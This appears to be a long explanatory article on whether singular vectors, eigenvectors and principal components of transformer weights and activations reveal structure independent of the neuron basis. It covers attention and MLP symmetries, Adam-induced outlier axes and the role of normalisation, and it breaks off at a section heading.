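# Singular vectors and eigenvectors of neural networks: do they reveal structure independent of the neuron basis?

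## What are spectral decompositions, and why apply them to a neural network?

A spectral decomposition rewrites a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) as a sum of simple pieces, each with its own directions and strength. The singular value decomposition (SVD) works for any matrix, and the eigendecomposition works for most square ones. Statisticians use these tools to find the main axes along which data vary, and engineers use them to find the natural modes of a vibrating structure.

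Neural networks consist largely of matrices, so spectral decompositions can be applied to them. As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman used one such method to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. Researchers now also ask whether the pieces a decomposition produces are parts of the network's computation or only a convenient summary.

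### The parts of a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training determines the matrix entries, called weights, which then stay fixed. The lists of numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and the neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron.

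Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small and public, the vector has 768 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in a way that much later work follows. Each token's vector starts a running sum called the residual stream, which does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a result back in.

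Attention heads move information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A head has four weight matrices, but they affect the computation only through two products. The QK matrix combines the vectors at two positions into a score, and the scores determine how much the head attends from one position to the other. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from the attended position and writes at the current one. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but the computation inside a head uses only 64 dimensions, so neither matrix can have more than 64 nonzero singular values.

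The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Its input matrix W₁ maps the stream vector h to a longer vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function σ then acts on each entry of that vector, and an output matrix W₂ maps the result back to the size of the stream. With the constant terms b₁ and b₂, the layer adds W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to the stream. Researchers usually call the entries of the longer vector the transformer's neurons.

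After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction of the next token. A researcher can also multiply any direction in the residual stream by this matrix to see which tokens score highest.

Normalisation layers complicate this picture slightly because they rescale the stream before it enters each layer. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed part of normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a single scale factor that varies with the input. An analysis of the weights alone cannot include that factor.

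### Reading, scaling and writing

The SVD writes a matrix M as a sum of terms,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here the right singular vectors vᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the left singular vectors uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative and, by convention, listed from largest to smallest. When M multiplies an input x, each term multiplies the component of x along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The full list of singular values, or of eigenvalues, is called the spectrum.

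For example, the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has two singular values. The larger is σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71, with v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and u₁ = (1, 3)/√10. The smaller is σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24, with v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. M is the sum of σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, which has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ, which has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The input x = (1, 0) has a component of about 0.71 along both v₁ and v₂. The first term multiplies this component by σ₁ to get 4.74 and outputs 4.74u₁ ≈ (1.5, 4.5). The second multiplies it by σ₂ to get 1.58 and outputs 1.58u₂ ≈ (1.5, −0.5). The outputs add up to (3, 4), which equals Mx.

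The k largest terms add up to the closest approximation to M that any sum of k such terms can give, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. In the example, the larger term accounts for 45 of the 50 units of squared size, or 90%. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial for interpretability researchers, concludes that the largest terms are the most important parts of a matrix. That is true of the matrix on its own, when every input direction counts equally. But a network's activations are much larger along some directions than others, so a term with a large singular value may have little effect because the activations are small along its input direction.

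An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. The matrix above sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. Neither eigenvector is a singular vector, and the two are not perpendicular. Eigenvectors compare a matrix's output with its input, which makes sense only if both are in the same space. This is true of the OV matrix, which maps the residual stream to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads have large negative OV eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current token. Such a head adds the negative of what it reads, and they suggest that it may delete information from the stream.

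The two decompositions are related through the products MᵀM and MMᵀ. The right singular vectors of M are the eigenvectors of MᵀM, the left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of MMᵀ, and the squared singular values are the corresponding eigenvalues.

Principal components are the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vectors vary together over many inputs. Suppose a network with two neurons produces the four activation vectors (3, 0), (4, 5), (−3, 0) and (−4, −5). Their average is zero, and their covariance matrix has rows (12.5, 10) and (10, 12.5). The first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 22.5, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 2.5. These components are also the right singular vectors of M from the earlier example, because the data consist of the rows of M and their negatives. In general, the principal components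 of a set of activations are the right singular vectors of the matrix whose rows are the activations minus their average.

The SVD of a weight matrix needs no data. Principal components are computed with the same arithmetic, but they depend on which texts or images the researcher ran through the network.

### Why single neurons disappointed

Studying a network one neuron at a time had some early success in image models, where certain neurons respond to curves and others to dogs' heads. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and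 academic citations. No short description of such a neuron helps much in predicting what the network will do.

Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it is usually assumed to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. That direction may align with a single neuron or combine many. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for the mixed neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to represent several artificial features in fewer dimensions, for example five features in two. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was rarely present, the network represented more features than it had dimensions, using directions that were not perpendicular,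 which caused some interference between features. This is called superposition, and it is a problem for the SVD, which never returns more directions than there are dimensions.

Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, as a simple example from Bricken and colleagues shows. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and that each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

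The most widely used remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each activation vector x as b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where b is a constant and nearly all of the strengths fᵢ(x) are zero for any given input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions, trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. These directions were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

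However, an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so part of each activation stays unexplained. The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes.

Some researchers still find neurons useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that carries subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP. Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside it, before the output matrix mixes them, and needed sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which put neurons on par with SAE features. So whether neurons disappoint depends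 partly on where in the network one looks and on what one wants from them. A small set of neurons can carry a behaviour even if each also responds to other things.

### The hope behind spectral methods

The SVD of a weight matrix takes seconds to compute for a small model, requires no second network, and reconstructs the matrix exactly. If its terms turned out to be meaningful, researchers would have natural units with little extra work. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats each term of an MLP matrix as a detector joined to an effector, and presents the method as a training-free alternative to SAEs. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) likewise reads each term as a trigger, a write and a strength. It also objects to SAEs on principle, because the meaning of an SAE direction depends on a separately trained codebook, and the rule by which the network's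 own weights write to the residual stream remains implicit.

Another reason to use spectral decompositions is that they can be computed without data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes attention heads in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and contrasts this with methods that must first run large datasets through the model. *Beyond Components* uses decomposition to study models in finer detail. It splits attention heads and MLPs, which researchers commonly treat as indivisible units, into perpendicular singular directions to look for separate computations inside each one.

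There is some reason to expect the SVD to reveal structure in a neural network. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* observes that a term of the SVD resembles an MLP neuron, which also has an input direction and an output direction, but with a nonlinear function between them. However, the SVD's directions are perpendicular by definition, whatever the network has learned. If the network's features are not perpendicular, singular vectors cannot match all of them.

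### Testing whether a component matters

A common test of any proposed unit is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component or direction and measures how the network's output changes. A simple way to remove it is to set its activation to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zeroing in *Interpretability in the Wild* and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes the variation between inputs but keeps the average.

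Their test case, indirect object identification (IOI), has become standard, and several spectral studies use it. A model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. When they ablated the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little began copying it instead. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the component was contributing nothing. A large effect is easier to interpret, but it still needs a comparison, since removing enough of any part of a network will damage it.

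### Four claims to keep apart

The claim that singular vectors "reveal the structure" of a network may mean any of four things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that the directions are intrinsic, meaning they do not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. One can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. After such a rotation, the stream's axes correspond to different directions, but the singular vectors of an OV matrix rotate with the stream and still pick out the same ones. Other changes of coordinates may not preserve them. One can prove this claim without experiments, but it establishes little about trained networks, because the singular vectors of a random matrix are just as well defined.

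A direction is readable if people can say what it stands for. The usual evidence is a list of the tokens that score highest when the unembedding matrix is applied to the direction. People easily find themes in short lists, so these lists need to be compared with lists from random directions, preferably by judges who do not know which are which. Barez and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that an explanation should help people predict what the model will do on inputs they have not seen.

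A direction is causal if changing it changes the network's behaviour. To test for this, Barez and colleagues ask whether the behaviour suffers when a component is removed, whether that component can sustain the behaviour alone, and whether other behaviours stay intact. They also recommend removing random components of the same size as a control. This control is important for spectral methods because deleting the term with the largest singular value necessarily removes more of the matrix than deleting any other single term.

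The most ambitious claim is that a set of directions is complete, meaning that it includes everything the computation uses. The SVD is always complete arithmetically, because its terms add up to the matrix. But each term is not necessarily a single unit of computation, since it may blend several features or contain only part of one. Causal evidence does not establish completeness either. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other places or forms.

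## Is the neuron basis arbitrary?

A choice of coordinates is arbitrary if we can switch to another, adjust the weights to match, and get the same output for every input. With some restrictions, this is true of a transformer's residual stream and of the space inside each attention head. It is mostly untrue inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Training can still distinguish axes that the architecture does not, because the most common optimizer works in the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

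### Rotating the residual stream

Suppose we replace every residual stream vector h with Rh, where R is a rotation (here, any linear map that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections). To compensate, we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. A reading matrix W then computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The activations inside the layers and the logits therefore stay the same. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same R has to apply to the token embeddings, every layer and the unembedding, because all layers add to one stream.

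Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace R, with its inverse replacing Rᵀ. Normalisation rules out stretching. RMSNorm, the version used in the Llama models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length, and a rotation preserves length. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The gains depend on the axes, but one can fold them into the matrices applied next, and the remaining operation commutes with every rotation.

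GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction of the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) by removing the component along it. For example, the subtraction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), but if (1, 1) is first rotated to (√2, 0), the result is about (0.71, −0.71). A rotation therefore preserves the function only if it keeps the all-ones vector in place or reverses it. In GPT-2 small, such rotations can still mix the other 767 dimensions freely. Reordering the coordinates also keeps the all-ones vector in place, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this symmetry for a whole transformer block with LayerNorm.

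Even this restriction depends on how we store the weights. If we adjust them so that every vector the embeddings and layers write to the residual stream has mean zero, the stream never has a component along the all-ones vector. LayerNorm is then equivalent to RMSNorm, and every rotation is allowed again.

### Inside an attention head

A head in GPT-2 small has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which each turn a 768-entry stream vector into a 64-entry one. Up to a constant, the attention score between positions with stream vectors x and y is (W_Qx)ᵀ(W_Ky), or xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix A, replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves the score unchanged, because W_QᵀW_K becomes W_QᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K and the two middle factors cancel.

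The value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O allow the same kind of change. The head takes a weighted average of the vectors W_Vy and multiplies it by W_O, so replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_OB⁻¹, for any invertible B, leaves the head's output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists both changes, along with reordering the heads.

The choice of basis is freer here than in the residual stream, because A and B can stretch as well as rotate. The lengths of a head's query vectors and the angles between them are therefore as arbitrary as the axes. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, A and B contain about 1.2 million numbers that can take almost any value without affecting the output. An SVD of W_Q alone depends on the choice of A, but an SVD of the QK matrix does not.

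Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary position encoding, which restricts the choice of A. The encoding splits a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A change of coordinates must commute with all these rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a rotation of the queries and keys commutes with them only if it turns each pair within its own plane. For a head with 128 dimensions, that leaves 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation.

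Rotary encoding also allows rescaling. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the case of one factor per head, and the same algebra allows a separate factor for each pair of coordinates. Rotary encoding therefore fixes the planes but leaves the two axes within each plane arbitrary. It doesn't restrict the value and output matrices, because it acts only on queries and keys. Where several query heads share one key and value head, as in many recent models, they must also share the change of coordinates.

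### Inside an MLP

The MLP's nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron separately, so applying it before a rotation generally gives a different result from applying it after. For example, the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the activations (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first turns (1, −1) into about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Adjusting the neighbouring matrices therefore cannot generally compensate for a rotation.

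One can reorder an MLP's neurons without changing its function by reordering the rows of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that each MLP can be reordered independently. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its output weights by c, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). GPT-2's activation function, GELU, does not have this property. Llama's MLPs multiply two branches together entry by entry, and only one branch passes through a nonlinear function. One can rescale the other branch, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows.

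None of these changes mixes two neurons. A neuron's position in the list is arbitrary, and sometimes its scale is too, but the direction it reads and the line it writes along are fixed relative to the residual stream.

The neuron basis is special because of how activation functions are designed. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) proposes nonlinear functions that change only the length of the whole activation vector, not its direction. Such a function commutes with every rotation, so no set of neurons is special. We can then use the SVD to write a layer's weights as RΛQᵀ, move Qᵀ into the layer before and R into the layer after, and keep only the diagonal matrix Λ. This leaves the network's function unchanged, but each unit in the layer now connects to exactly one unit in the next. Standard transformers do not permit this step,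 although spectral methods would be much simpler to justify if they did.

### Large values on a few axes

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, although the architecture gives little reason for any coordinate to differ from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

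To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. A vector with one huge coordinate among 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. If features pointed in directions unrelated to the axes, each would spread over many coordinates, and the entries of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations brought it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the original axes. A kurtosis of 3 before rotation would not have shown that the basis was arbitrary, because activations can have that kurtosis in a privileged basis too.

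LayerNorm was one possible cause of the extreme values, since it depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not subtract the average and has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and the extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.

Another suspect was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. This might make it useful to keep large features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the finished model's weights. The loss rose by a tiny amount, less than the variation between random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers:

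- With one rotation shared by all layers, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. The extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computation.
- With a different rotation for each read and write, the extreme values almost disappeared.

Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer does not need the special axes. The axes seem to arise because many layers are trained in the same coordinates. This left Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, as the main suspected cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it.

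### How Adam favours the stored axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its step rotates with the coordinates. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), SGD's step lies along (3, 4), while Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates and lies along (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0) gives an equivalent problem, but Adam's first step now lies along the gradient.

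Direct comparisons support the suspicion. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD with momentum, and 3.2 with SGD without it. The paper also tested a version of Adam that computes its running estimates in randomly rotated coordinates. The model trained with this version had a kurtosis of 3.0 and predicted text almost as well as the one trained with ordinary Adam. This comparison is the most informative because it keeps Adam's adaptive steps and changes only the coordinates used to compute them.

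But Kaul and colleagues got these results after also giving the normalisation layers a single gain and letting attention weights sum to less than one. Rotated Adam produced a kurtosis of 381 when they went back to a separate gain for each coordinate, and 323 with ordinary attention weights. In a Llama-style model with ordinary attention weights, rotating Adam left kurtosis at about 170 for tokens after the first. It fell to 6.9 only when they changed the attention weights as well. So Adam is a major cause of the special axes, but not the only one.

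*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam's results also depend on the coordinates inside attention heads. Singh trained a small transformer on addition modulo 47, alongside a copy in which each head's query and key matrices had been rotated together. The two models started out computing exactly the same function and were trained on the same data in the same order. With SGD, they stayed equivalent apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and the difference between their QK matrices ended up 56% as large as the matrix itself. So although rotating the coordinates inside a finished model's heads leaves its QK matrices unchanged, the arbitrary choice of coordinates at the start of training affects which QK matrices Adam learns.

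Adam may benefit from the axes in which the parameters are stored. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space, although some structured rotations did no harm or even helped. This is compatible with the results on the residual stream, because rotating the stream mixes weights with similar roles, while rotating the whole parameter space can mix weights from quite different parts of the network.

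A special axis is not necessarily interpretable. The same coordinates hold the extreme values whatever the input, and Kaul and colleagues suspect that the optimizer produces these values as a by-product and that they do not represent a feature of the text. They are partly a nuisance for spectral methods, since a few very large coordinates can dominate the principal components.

### Do neurons lose their meaning under rotation?

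In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a single neuron in an image network with those that most strongly activated a random direction in the same layer. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, which suggested that neurons had no special status. In 2017, Bau and colleagues used a stricter test, Network Dissection, which counts the units whose responses match labelled concepts such as objects and textures. The count fell when they rotated the layer's coordinates, even though a rotation loses no information. Both results can be right, because random directions can pass the weaker test and still match concepts less closely than neurons do.

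Brown, Vyas and Bansal, in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), found that a neuron basis can be special to one network without being the only basis that would work. A linear network can undo an arbitrary rotation of its representations, but a nonlinear one cannot, so the nonlinear network's axes matter. Networks trained from different random starting points did not arrive at the same basis, even when they were wide. Their bases became much more alike when the researchers froze a few early layers at the same weights.

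These studies leave open whether activations follow the neurons or the axes along which the nonlinear function acts, since the two normally coincide. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separated the two by training small image networks with activation functions that acted along directions other than the neuron axes. The method sweeps a cone around the planes spanned by pairs of chosen directions and counts the activation vectors inside it, so clusters appear as peaks in the count. The activations did not cluster before training. Afterwards they clustered around the directions of the activation function, or directly opposite them, and not around the neuron axes. Bird used gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so Adam and LayerNorm cannot explain the result.

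The networks were small autoencoders trained to reproduce images of digits or simple objects, so the result may not fully apply to language models. But it shows that the shape of the nonlinear function alone can pull activations towards certain axes.

### Directions that are special because of their content

Some directions might be special because of what they do, whether or not they line up with any axis. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) argues this about the prediction direction, which is the unembedding matrix's row for the token the model is about to predict. Unlike an outlier coordinate, this direction changes with every prediction.

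Guda studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The prediction direction lay at 84–87° to the main axes along which activations vary between prompts. This is weak evidence of a special role, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically meet at about 89°.

In interventions on ten models, Guda removed the prediction direction, found the leading principal components of what was left, and scrambled them at each step of text generation. The output changed at the first token for 64% of prompts. When Guda scrambled the next group of components instead, the first change came five or six tokens into the output on average. For a random group of 12 directions, it came after about 23 tokens.

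However, the groups also differ in how much the activations vary along them, which could explain the difference in timing even if the prediction direction has no special role. Guda acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether a runner-up token's direction or a random direction would give the same ordering.

Guda describes a July 2026 Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as concurrent work with a similar picture, but it has better controls. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each vocabulary token by averaging, over a thousand texts, how a change in the residual stream affects the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified these directions roughly 10 times as much as random ones. It amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more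 than random ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also searched for attention heads that copy the token directions from one position to another without scrambling them. A small group of heads stood out, but no comparable group did when they randomly rotated all the directions together, which preserved their lengths and angles. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off an equal number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

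The network's weights therefore act differently on these directions than on rotated versions of them. The coordinates of the residual stream are still just as arbitrary. If the stream and the weights are rotated together, the token directions rotate too and keep their role, but the outliers spread across many coordinates and no longer stand out. There are also more token directions than dimensions, so an SVD could not return them all.

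### Where one can replace the neuron basis

In the residual stream, researchers can replace the coordinate axes with singular vectors or principal components without changing the function the model computes. The axes carry traces of training, but these reflect the optimizer and the normalisation more than what the model computes. The case for replacing the axes is stronger inside an attention head, because lengths and angles in the stored coordinates are arbitrary too. Rotary encoding is the exception, because a basis for the queries and keys that mixes its rotation planes hides how the head uses position.

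Replacing neurons with singular vectors makes it harder to divide an MLP's computation into independent parts. W₁ can be decomposed exactly, and its right singular vectors are well-defined directions in the residual stream. Its left singular vectors, however, are weighted mixtures of neurons, up to 3,072 of them in GPT-2 small. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the effect of one singular component depends on which others are present at the same time. This separate treatment of neurons may help explain why so few of them were enough to carry subject–verb agreement in Llama.

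## What in a spectral decomposition is independent of the basis?

Rotating the coordinates leaves the singular values of a matrix unchanged and rotates its singular vectors. If W = UΣVᵀ is an SVD, and we rotate the input space by Q and the output space by R, the matrix becomes RWQᵀ = (RU)Σ(QV)ᵀ, which is an SVD with the same Σ. Stretching or shearing the coordinates usually changes the singular values, and the new singular vectors are usually not the old ones written in the new coordinates. Eigenvalues can stay the same under stretching and shearing, but only for a matrix that maps a space to itself.

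### One map in sheared coordinates

Let W = diag(3, 1), the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its top right singular vector is (1, 0). Now describe the inputs with different axes, keeping (1, 0) but replacing (0, 1) with (1, 1). An input with new coordinates (a, b) is then the vector a(1, 0) + b(1, 1). The output coordinates stay as they were. In the new coordinates, the same map has the matrix

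W′ = [[3, 3], [0, 1]].

The singular values of W′ are about 4.30 and 0.70, and its top right singular vector is about (0.69, 0.73). In the old coordinates this vector is (1.41, 0.73), which lies 27° away from the original singular vector, (1, 0). The change of coordinates has therefore changed the top singular direction itself.

The difference comes from how we measure length. The top right singular vector is the input of length 1 with the longest output. The usual formula gives (0.69, 0.73) a length of 1 in the new coordinates, but the same vector has length 1.59 in the old ones. Its output has length 4.30 either way, so the map stretches the vector by a factor of 4.30 if we measure the input in the new coordinates and 2.71 if we measure it in the old ones.

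We can recover the original answer by changing the formula for length along with the coordinates. A general formula is ‖x‖² = xᵀMx, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Such a matrix defines an inner product, which determines both lengths and angles. The singular values of the sheared map are 3 and 1 again if we use M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] for the inputs. Every SVD depends on an inner product on the input space and another on the output space, and the standard algorithm uses the identity matrix for both.

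The singular values and singular vectors of W depend on the inner products chosen for its input and output spaces. If W is invertible, we can choose input coordinates in which its matrix is the identity and every singular value is 1. Only the rank, the number of nonzero singular values, stays the same under all invertible changes of the input and output coordinates. Principal components also depend on the inner product, since whitening turns any full-rank covariance matrix into the identity, after which every direction has the same variance.

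*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which linear transformations preserve them. Any invertible linear transformation preserves the span of a set of centred activations. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and the leading principal subspace, and distances change even under uniform rescaling. Methods that return a direction can therefore make different assumptions. Taking the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs requires no inner product, but finding a principal component does, because it involves ranking directions by variance.

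### Maps and scores

The OV matrix W maps the residual stream to itself, so any change of coordinates applies to both its input and its output. If the old coordinates x and the new coordinates x′ are related by x = Sx′, W becomes S⁻¹WS. An eigenvector v with Wv = λv becomes S⁻¹v, the same vector in the new coordinates, and its eigenvalue is still λ. Changing coordinates with the shear above turns diag(3, 1) into [[3, 2], [0, 1]]. The eigenvalues are still 3 and 1, but the singular values are now about 3.65 and 0.82.

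The QK matrix W is a bilinear form rather than a map, because it takes two stream vectors x and y and returns a score xᵀWy. The same change of coordinates turns W into SᵀWS. For W = diag(3, 1) and the same shear, the result is [[3, 3], [3, 4]], whose eigenvalues are about 6.54 and 0.46. Its singular values are the same, because the matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues are positive. The change of coordinates alters both spectra but leaves the score of every pair of vectors unchanged.

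| Matrix | In new coordinates, x = Sx′ | Unchanged if S is a rotation | Unchanged for any invertible S |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input matrix | WS | singular values | neither spectrum |
| OV matrix | S⁻¹WS | singular values and eigenvalues | eigenvalues |
| QK matrix | SᵀWS | singular values and eigenvalues | neither spectrum |
| Covariance of activations | S⁻¹C(S⁻¹)ᵀ | eigenvalues | neither spectrum |

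Eigenvalues are more robust for the OV matrix, but they can leave out most of what a head does. If an OV matrix has a single term, σuvᵀ, its only possible nonzero eigenvalue is σ(v·u). When the head reads along one direction and writes along a perpendicular one, all the eigenvalues are therefore zero, however strongly it writes. Eigenvalues are useful for studying whether a head copies or cancels what it reads. Studying how it moves information from one part of the stream to another requires singular vectors, which depend on a measure of length.

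### Does normalisation supply a measure of length?

If we could stretch the residual stream freely, the singular values of the OV and QK matrices would be arbitrary. Normalisation rules this out because it uses a vector's ordinary length, so in this sense the architecture supplies an inner product.

The overall scale of the residual stream is arbitrary. If we double everything that the embeddings and layers write, the stream doubles and the next normalisation layer cancels the factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The singular values and eigenvalues of every OV matrix also double, because the heads now write twice as much in response to the same normalised input. The ratios between singular values and the signs of eigenvalues are therefore meaningful, but the absolute sizes of singular values and eigenvalues are not.

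The learned gains scale the normalised vector before the next matrices multiply it, so the network depends only on the product WG, where G is the diagonal matrix of gains. Halving one gain and doubling the matching column of every matrix that multiplies the result leaves the output unchanged. The SVD of W alone depends on this arbitrary division between W and G, while the SVD of WG does not. For example, if W = diag(3, 1) and the gains are 1 and 4, then WG = diag(3, 4), and the top input direction switches from the first axis to the second.

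The singular vectors are therefore intrinsic only if the gains are folded into the weights. The gains multiply only the input side of the OV matrix, but both sides of the QK matrix. Folding also changes the OV eigenvalues, because the gains stretch the unfolded matrix's input but not its output.

LayerNorm removes the component along the all-ones vector. So once the gains are folded into the reading matrix, adding the same number to every entry in a row doesn't change the output, but it can change the SVD considerably. Subtracting each row's average from its entries removes this ambiguity.

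After these steps, the ordinary SVD is well defined up to scale. But normalisation depends only on a vector's total length, so it gives no reason to think that equal steps along two directions affect the model's predictions equally. Some researchers have therefore tried to define length by how the model uses its vectors.

### The causal inner product

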